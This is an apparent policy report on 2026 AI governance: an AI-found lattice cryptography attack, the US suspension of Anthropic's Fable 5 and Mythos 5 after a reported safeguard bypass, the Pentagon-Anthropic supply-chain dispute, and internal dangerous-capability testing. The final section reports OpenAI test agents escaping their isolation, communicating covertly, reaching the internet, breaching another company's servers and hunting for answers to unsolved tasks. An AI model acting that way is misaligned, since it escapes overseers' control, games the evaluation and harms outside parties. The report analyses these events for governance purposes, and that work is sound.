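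An outside panel could review the same evidence as the developer before each launch and record a sealed, non-binding verdict. After twenty launches, people could see how often the panel disagreed with the developer and how long it took to decide. They would then have figures for the delay that an outside approver adds, though they still wouldn't know what would have happened after a refusal.

### The cryptography papers

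Defenders sometimes need a model's discoveries more than access to the model. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice-based cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had produced the results. One paper describes a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for protecting data from future quantum computers.

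The attack beats older methods only at sizes far beyond those in use. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three outside researchers said it would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. Even so, the result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the type of lattice that both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in a slower alternative.

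Anthropic decided when to publish. It had privately sent the findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. It also gave drafts to the US government, and had shared its July results on other encryption methods with the government before publishing them. As far as the published accounts show, neither the cryptographers nor the government had a veto.

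Twenty-one researchers, some of whom Anthropic had briefed, formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. They concluded that the attack fell far short of breaking the standards but would probably improve. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that they advised continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption and combining schemes based on different mathematics. Anyone with the training can check their reasoning, because the papers are public.

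However, keeping the review private allowed alarm to spread. The day before publication, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the group's website, and people began to speculate that AI had broken the encryption that banks use. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, later asked why it was left to "random folks like me" to reassure the public (The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)). A short notice from Anthropic that no system in use was at risk could have prevented much of the alarm without revealing the method.

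### The findings that nobody has published

In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, the US national cyber director's office and CISA, the agency that protects the country's computer infrastructure, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The NSA's own statement was more urgent. The agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" and told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The two statements are compatible, because spies can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it years later, when military secrets may still matter but most people's shopping records won't.

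Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, wrote that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's papers, and noted that the NSA's guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. A US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery but would not name the companies behind it, according to the Hindustan Times version, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The reassuring verdict on Anthropic's papers therefore does not cover the undisclosed findings.

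Keeping a flaw secret may be right until engineers have a repair, but it lets the companies and one government choose whom to warn. A bank in Brazil could be using an affected system without knowing it. Software companies conventionally publish a flaw within about 90 days of its discovery, which pressures everyone to finish the repair. That deadline would be too short for encryption, which can take years to replace, but governments could agree on a deadline for privately warning each other.

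## The US government's control over model releases, June to December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Within three months the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two newer models worldwide and approved the first customers for a new OpenAI model. No law required either company to seek the government's consent before a release, and on 2 June President Trump had signed an order that seemed to rule out such a requirement.

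### Executive Order 14409

The order, number 14409 in the Federal Register, requires several agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that this puts an intelligence agency in the lead instead of a civilian one. Because the criteria are classified, the public cannot comment on them, and a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies.

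Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

Under the order, the review of up to 30 days comes before a model's release to trusted partners, so defenders may have to wait for it too. News reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, and a long review would delay their access. The order has no faster track for urgent cases, though a review could take less than 30 days.

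Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence under export law ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the order in court.

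In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan the administration was considering to require Pentagon safety tests for models deployed to federal, state and local governments. The next day, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements. The June order left out the Pentagon requirement and relied instead on agreements of this kind.

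### Three weeks in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was a commercial release with strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

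The government then learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

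| Date | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter | No customers | No customers |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter | No customers | No customers |
| 23 June | Legion, a legal technology company, sues the government | No customers | No customers |
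| 26 June | The government approves a partial release | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | Access restored |

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design, came back before Fable. That makes sense if officials trusted the approved defenders more than they trusted Fable's safeguards. The letter's inclusion of Mythos 5 is harder to explain. A way around Fable's safeguards revealed little about Mythos 5, which relied on Anthropic's choice of users instead. The government may have worried about foreign staff at the partner organisations, but it could first have asked Anthropic to exclude them.

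Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected the same evening. The government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such bypasses, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost every new frontier release. It added that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

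### How serious was the bypass?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that the letter was a reluctant last resort.

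*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a much milder account. It says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit.

These comparisons are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what other people might have produced with the same method, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. But the public evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action.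 Officials may have had classified reasons, which nobody outside the government can assess.

The suspension led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had earlier refused to fix the problem, the government's power to stop the model made the company reverse its position within three weeks. It is much less clear whether the filter prevented any harm.

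Part of the difficulty was that nobody had agreed how bad a bypass must be before a developer should withdraw a model. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed to score each bypass on four questions:

1. How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
2. For how many kinds of attack does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
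4. How easily can someone obtain it?

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on at least the first question. A regulator could adopt such a scale and announce in advance what score would justify a suspension. The regulator should choose that score itself, because some of the companies drafting the scale make models that it might suspend.

### Does using a model count as an export?

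The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often sent them to companies selling chip technology to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

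According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the published letter relied on two provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Yet the letter covered almost every foreigner and did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

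Export rules may not cover the use of Fable 5. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but someone who uses Fable 5 receives only answers and never sees the model's weights or source code. The department's own earlier rules say that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as a release, and they treat cloud computing as a service outside export control. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law went that far.

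The government could reply that heavy use of a model lets a foreign company copy the model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. It could also argue that some outputs are themselves controlled technology, such as the information needed to build a cyberattack tool. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because of this second argument. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the letter required a licence for the models, not for particular outputs. It also compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, which is difficult but possible. The rules still don't treat handing over the finished program as this kind of export.

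Legion, which has staff in Canada, made some of these arguments in its lawsuit. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and the department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. Export law therefore worked as a veto even though it was doubtful that the law applied, because a company with 90 minutes to comply will usually obey first and dispute the controls later.

The next suspension could also be narrower. Mondaq reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' nationality. If Anthropic can tell foreigners from Americans, a similar letter would cut off only foreigners. That would do less damage in the United States, so the government might be more willing to order it, but a hospital in Kenya or Poland would still lose a defensive tool with no right to object.

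### GPT-5.6 and the word "approve"

On 26 June OpenAI said it was restricting its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request, to about 20 customers the administration had approved. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought the model was better at repairing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold. OpenAI also acknowledged unforeseen risks, particularly if people combined the model with other tools.

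OpenAI called the restriction temporary and said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but, as CNA quoted him, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Testing a model to judge whether it is too dangerous for general use is a separate power from choosing who gets it. Officials who pick a model's first 20 customers also decide which companies get a commercial advantage and which get protected first.

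OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days later. That is a modest delay for a discretionary release, and OpenAI may have agreed to it partly because it shared some of the government's doubts. But it agreed two weeks after Anthropic had, on Sacks's account, refused a request and then received a letter. OpenAI's managers would almost certainly have seen that refusing could bring a similar response.

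In mid-July, ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduced a CNBC report in which two people said the administration was extending this role by deciding which organisations could have the newest models. The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. One source said future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval, which left Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak in doubt.

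The White House denied that it approves model releases. An official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". But on 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

Both statements can be literally true, because the department had something to approve once it had imposed a licence requirement, whereas OpenAI received only a request. But the denial omits that OpenAI still limited its model to customers whom officials had accepted. The evidence for June is strong because it comes from public statements by Lutnick and the companies. CNBC's account of a permanent system relies on anonymous sources. Anthropic's later practice of reviewing its top-tier applicants with the government fits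 that account but doesn't confirm it.

### A framework that only participants can read

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that they met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework in Washington with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms, among others, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

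Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would receive the framework's details, and the framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October. Outsiders know from the order that it should cover how a developer asks whether a model qualifies, how officials must protect the model and its secrets during the review, and how the two sides choose trusted partners. They don't know whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, what happens if officials dislike what they find, or whether an urgent defensive release can move faster.

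Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the leading American products. If so, it would not cover Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that CNBC described in July as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the June suspension, called Kimi K3 concerning and warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it bogged itself down in rules that others ignored. His warning applies most strongly to defensive releases, because their value depends on a head start.

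Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Semafor's columnist was less alarmed, because he thought the science of testing models was so young that there was probably little to hide yet. He thought the framework was really useful for giving the government early knowledge of new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway.

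Classifying the tests is reasonable, because publishing them would show attackers what officials look for and help developers train models to pass them. These concerns don't justify hiding the procedure, because a spy would learn nothing useful from a rule that officials must answer within ten days or that a developer can appeal. The order classifies the tests but not the framework. The White House official accepted that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

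### Who tests the models?

Evidence about a model's dangers can come from CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing centre, which the administration has since renamed CAISSI. Its researchers tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government suspended a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly. Outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's account, because the centre has stopped publishing its research.

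Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) cited two former officials who said that the White House had recently asked the centre's managers to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter the centre's findings, for example by softening one to please a company. The centre has little protection against such pressure. In April its director lost the job within days of taking it, the next director resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now runs it as well. Its British counterpart has about eight times its budget.

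Others told the Associated Press that a closer link to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They may be right. The centre had little influence in June if its good opinion of the safeguards failed to prevent the suspension. But such influence helps an approver only if its test results reach the decision-maker unaltered. The simplest safeguard would be for the centre to publish a short verdict on each model after the decision, with any dangerous details removed. That would make it harder for companies to quote its approval selectively or for officials to misreport its objections.

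Since October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has led a presidential "Super Intelligence Force". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, says Clayton's appointment helps present model safety as a national security matter that calls for discretion and secrecy. Such discretion and secrecy suit a decision about foreign hackers better than one about a commercial product that hundreds of millions of people use.

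### One veto for two kinds of release

The government has a reasonable case for acting as it did. It has intelligence about attackers and no profit motive, and it can argue that stopping first is often wise when a new danger appears. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless states this argument in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*: if officials believed that foreigners could unlock cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access and settle the technical merits afterwards.

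That reasoning resembles the earlier argument that a halt should need fewer approvals than a release, but it supports a short halt much better than a long one. In the earlier illustration, a dangerous model does harm of 500. A defensive model with a benefit of 300 spread over 90 days loses about 47 in a 14-day suspension, the length of the one on Mythos 5. Even if the suspension would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeds about 9%. A discretionary model with a benefit of 10 over the same 90 days loses only 2 in 18 days, the length of the controls on Fable 5, so suspending it is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds one in 250. The same doubtful report of danger could therefore justify suspending the discretionary model but not the defensive one.

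These figures probably overstate what defenders lost in June, because the letter did not affect Anthropic's other models and Glasswing partners presumably kept Mythos Preview. The figures also understate how much people relied on Fable 5, which Anthropic described as a product for hundreds of millions of people. Even so, because one letter covered both models, officials had no occasion to weigh the two cases separately until they began negotiating.

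R Street, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, so they are poorly suited to software. The June case partly contradicts this, because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled and could switch the model off within hours. The argument is much stronger for published weights.

Critics have a stronger argument about fairness. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models, with no law or process. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities, and Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the action against a company that was fighting his department in court. None of this proves a political motive, but the suspicion remains because the letter gave no reasons and no end date. Three months later, Hegseth's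 counter-drone memo required officials who refuse a request to sign an explanation. The Commerce Department could have done the same, in a classified annex if necessary.

The June letter was a full veto because it stopped both deployments after the developer had approved them. The government's role in releasing GPT-5.6 was closer to authorisation, since it had to accept each early customer. Both models came back only after their developers had dealt with officials, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the end of the controls to security commitments. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, staff to work beside them and computing power for their research, though some of this continued existing work. The scheme that the order calls voluntary therefore benefited considerably from a suspension imposed under another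 law.

Two cases in one month show that the US government can stop a release quickly. They don't show that it makes better decisions than a developer, because the government has published neither its evidence nor its standard. They also don't show that an official veto must be slow or arbitrary, because the agencies were improvising with a law written for other purposes.

The companies don't reject a government veto. Dario Amodei had called for one days before the letter arrived, provided that it relied on outside assessment and guarded against favouritism. Sexton's proposal for Third Way would give the power a basis in law. Congress may take this up in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that a business leaders' group has called for legal authority to halt catastrophically risky models, and that Trahan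 is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Politico's description of her new version mentions wider incident reporting and audits, but no decision by officials before a launch. Trump could veto a bill that limited his discretion, and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

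## When the state wants a deployment and the developer refuses

In June 2026 the US government stopped two deployments that Anthropic had approved. Four months earlier, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude in ways the company would not allow, and it punished the company for refusing. Should a developer's consent count when a government says it needs a model for defence?

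### The two uses Anthropic excluded

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. In January Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

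NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who decides, not about a particular operation.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Dario Amodei publicly refused two days later.

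On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 4 March Anthropic received letters designating it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The same day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

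### How much control did Anthropic have?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A developer can restrict a military customer in several ways, some of which give the developer much more power than others.

| Type of control | When it takes effect | Could it interrupt an operation? | Did Anthropic have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
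| Refusing to sell | Before delivery | No, if the military has another supplier | Yes |
| Limiting use by contract | After delivery, if the customer complies or a court enforces the limit | Not directly | Yes |
| Training the model to refuse | Whenever someone makes a forbidden request | Yes | Disputed |
| Disabling the model remotely | Whenever the developer chooses | Yes | No, on military systems |

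Refusing to sell lets a developer block the use of its own product, but the operation can still go ahead if someone else sells a comparable product. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A contractual limit also gives a developer less control than it seems to. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it could have complained or sued only if it had learned of a breach some other way.

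Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on a military system, and the government did not dispute this in court. (Fable 5 was different, because it ran on servers that Anthropic controlled.)

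Trained refusals are harder to assess. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. But a federal appeals court in Washington later concluded that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

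These findings conflict less if they refer to different times. Anthropic could train its next model to refuse more requests, but it couldn't change the one already in service. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before installing it, so they could notice new refusals, though perhaps not rare ones.

For urgent defence, a refusal trained into the model may be worse than a human veto, because an officer can't get the developer to change the model within minutes. A human veto can also be too slow. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two limits. That would be unworkable during a missile attack. The two sides could instead write a standing authorisation into the contract, listing the defensive systems that may operate without a call to the company.

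### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online | The designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Interim decision | 26 March: Lin issues a preliminary injunction blocking all three | 8 April: three judges refuse to suspend the designation |
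| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most of its claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins by two votes to one |

When the Washington judges refused the stay, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. They were deciding who should bear the burden of waiting, and the court still had to rule on the designation itself.

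The final rulings differ partly because the two laws are different. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system or maliciously add something to it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do either, and concluded that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising them. No law authorised Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, as the government conceded.

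Section 4713 applies to "any person" who might manipulate a product in ways that affect how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that Anthropic does this openly when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but its intentions didn't matter under this law.

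Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat. The majority's reading is broad. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and in June the government itself had suspended Fable 5 because it thought the model's safeguards were too weak.

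The judges also disagreed about urgency. Lin held that the Pentagon had shown no emergency that could excuse it from warning Anthropic and hearing its reply first. Morse (2026) explains in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the Washington majority accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent national-security grounds. The majority thought prompt notice afterwards, with a chance to object, was enough.

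Lin has the better argument on this point. The main fear in Michael's memo was of something Anthropic couldn't do, and an exchange of letters could have corrected the mistake within days. The majority may be right that Hegseth would have made the same decision anyway, because he would still have objected to the two limits. But a hearing would have made him decide on accurate information, and there was time for one, because Trump's order had given the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude.

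On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Unless the court has acted since, as of December 2026 the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but may not enforce the wider boycott.

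### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The Pentagon's basic argument is democratic, since voters can remove a president who misuses the military but can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon also says it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). If suppliers could object to individual operations, a company might learn military secrets in order to decide whether to agree, or might refuse for commercial reasons while claiming moral ones.

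Several suppliers with vetoes would be worse than one, because any of them could wrongly block a justified operation. The military could reduce that risk by finding substitutes before a crisis, but it could hardly find them during a missile attack.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon feared this kind of interference. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. However, the executive did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. The episode also shows how loosely a government can use the word "defence", since seizing a foreign leader, whether or not it is justified, is quite different from shooting down a missile.

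Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. It told the Pentagon that lethal autonomous warfare was beyond Claude's current abilities. A use can be lawful and still be unsafe, because the law doesn't set a maximum error rate for every new weapon. A system that misidentifies one target in 1,000 will make, on average, one mistake every 50 days at 20 decisions a day, but 20 mistakes a day at 20,000. A developer that has studied a model's failures may foresee this before its customer does.

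But the Pentagon knows more about the battlefield than the developer does, even if it knows less about the model. It also tests each model on tasks like those it has in mind, and Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises those tests. This division of knowledge is a good reason to make the developer disclose known failures, and to make a military tester independent of the commander answer the developer's warning in writing, but it is a weaker reason to give the developer the final decision.

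The reliability argument applies less well to domestic surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but its broader objection was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that legislators never anticipated. An analyst might need a week to piece together one person's movements from records the government may lawfully hold, but software could do it for millions of people. Anthropic may be right that existing law is inadequate, but knowing how Claude works gives it no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have.

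That decision belongs to Congress and the courts. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves much of that decision to the executive, which interprets the law in secret programmes and writes some of the rules itself. A supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for legislation, but it may be the only objection anyone outside the government can make before such a programme starts. The people under surveillance won't know enough to object, and foreign civilians near an autonomous weapon can't vote in US elections.

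A developer should therefore be free to refuse to sell, and to state its limits openly before the military depends on its product. The developer has a much weaker claim to control a system already in use, particularly in an emergency. The government should be equally free to choose another supplier and, as Lawfare points out, doesn't need extraordinary powers to end a contract. If the government can also threaten a company's business with other customers, the company's agreement counts for much less as consent. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

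### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Section 101 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before its other orders. If Anthropic had refused to sell Claude at all, the Act would have been a plausible way to keep the military supplied.

Removing the two limits would have been harder. Commerce Department rules allow a supplier to reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier doesn't supply the product ordered. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, and that a version of Claude retrained to refuse nothing would be a new product. The Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic had already rewritten its policy for military customers, so the terms were negotiable.

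Section 101 excludes employment contracts, so the government could order the company to deliver a model but could not use that section to make a particular engineer work on it. An order also could not make Claude more reliable or an otherwise unlawful use lawful. Congress must periodically renew most of the Act's powers, so a future government might not have them.

Hegseth threatened to use the Act but chose the designations instead. Lin found the two threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. Both could be sincere, since an army can badly need a product and still distrust its maker, but later events make her suspicion more plausible. In April, while the government was arguing in court that it couldn't trust Anthropic, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports said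 that the NSA had begun using it.

### What OpenAI accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" but bars the military from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI later added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

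The contract's limit on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's because it depends partly on Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human decision before each strike, and the department was already due to revise it. If the department relaxed its policy, the contract might allow more without being amended.

However, OpenAI says it kept more technical control. It would run the model in the cloud with its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff would stay involved. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later obtained. Outsiders can't easily test that criticism, but if the filters do work, one could block a lawful request during an attack. The Pentagon had given that kind of failure as a reason for excluding Claude.

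## Dangerous tests and internal use: who approved them and who was affected

An OpenAI model broke into another company's servers in July 2026 during an internal test of how well it could attack computers. OpenAI never intended to sell or release the model, unlike the one in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which the military had bought. Developers run such tests on their own authority, and in 2026 several tests reached the computers of people who had not agreed to take part.

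### Is a dangerous test defensive?

OpenAI runs such tests to measure what its models can do and decide what safeguards they need before release, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It switches off some safeguards for the test, because a filter that blocked attacks would also hide the model's ability to carry them out. If a model gets out during testing, it can therefore be more dangerous than the same model in a customer's hands.

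A developer that tests its own model is mostly guarding against its own product, as a car maker does in a crash test, so the test's protective purpose does not make it a defensive deployment. The test has some defensive value to the extent that its results help others prepare for similar models from rival developers.

Most tests are also discretionary. If a developer delays both the test and the release by a month, nobody loses protection. Delay does more harm when customers already use the model and the test would show whether a suspected fault is real. The July tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, so postponing them might have delayed useful information. But a research prototype caused most of the damage, and its test could have waited.

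### The July test at OpenAI

The ExploitGym test gives AI agents 898 tasks that involve breaking into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Instead, they left each other messages in a shared software service, found a way online and looked for answers. Of the tasks they discussed in those messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. An approver who had asked what the agents would do when they got stuck might have foreseen the danger.

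In its technical report, OpenAI calls this "routine testing", and its account of the events identifies nobody who approved it. Staff could certainly stop the test, and they had several opportunities:

- In late May a team noticed an agent using the message system, and some unauthorised internet access.
- On 27 June a security alert led on-call staff to the test. They advised that there was no need to stop it.
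- On 5 July, after an outage, staff took the affected service offline. The leaders handling the incident did not know how the agents had been using it to communicate.
- On 7 July OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. The next day agents reached the internet by a new route.

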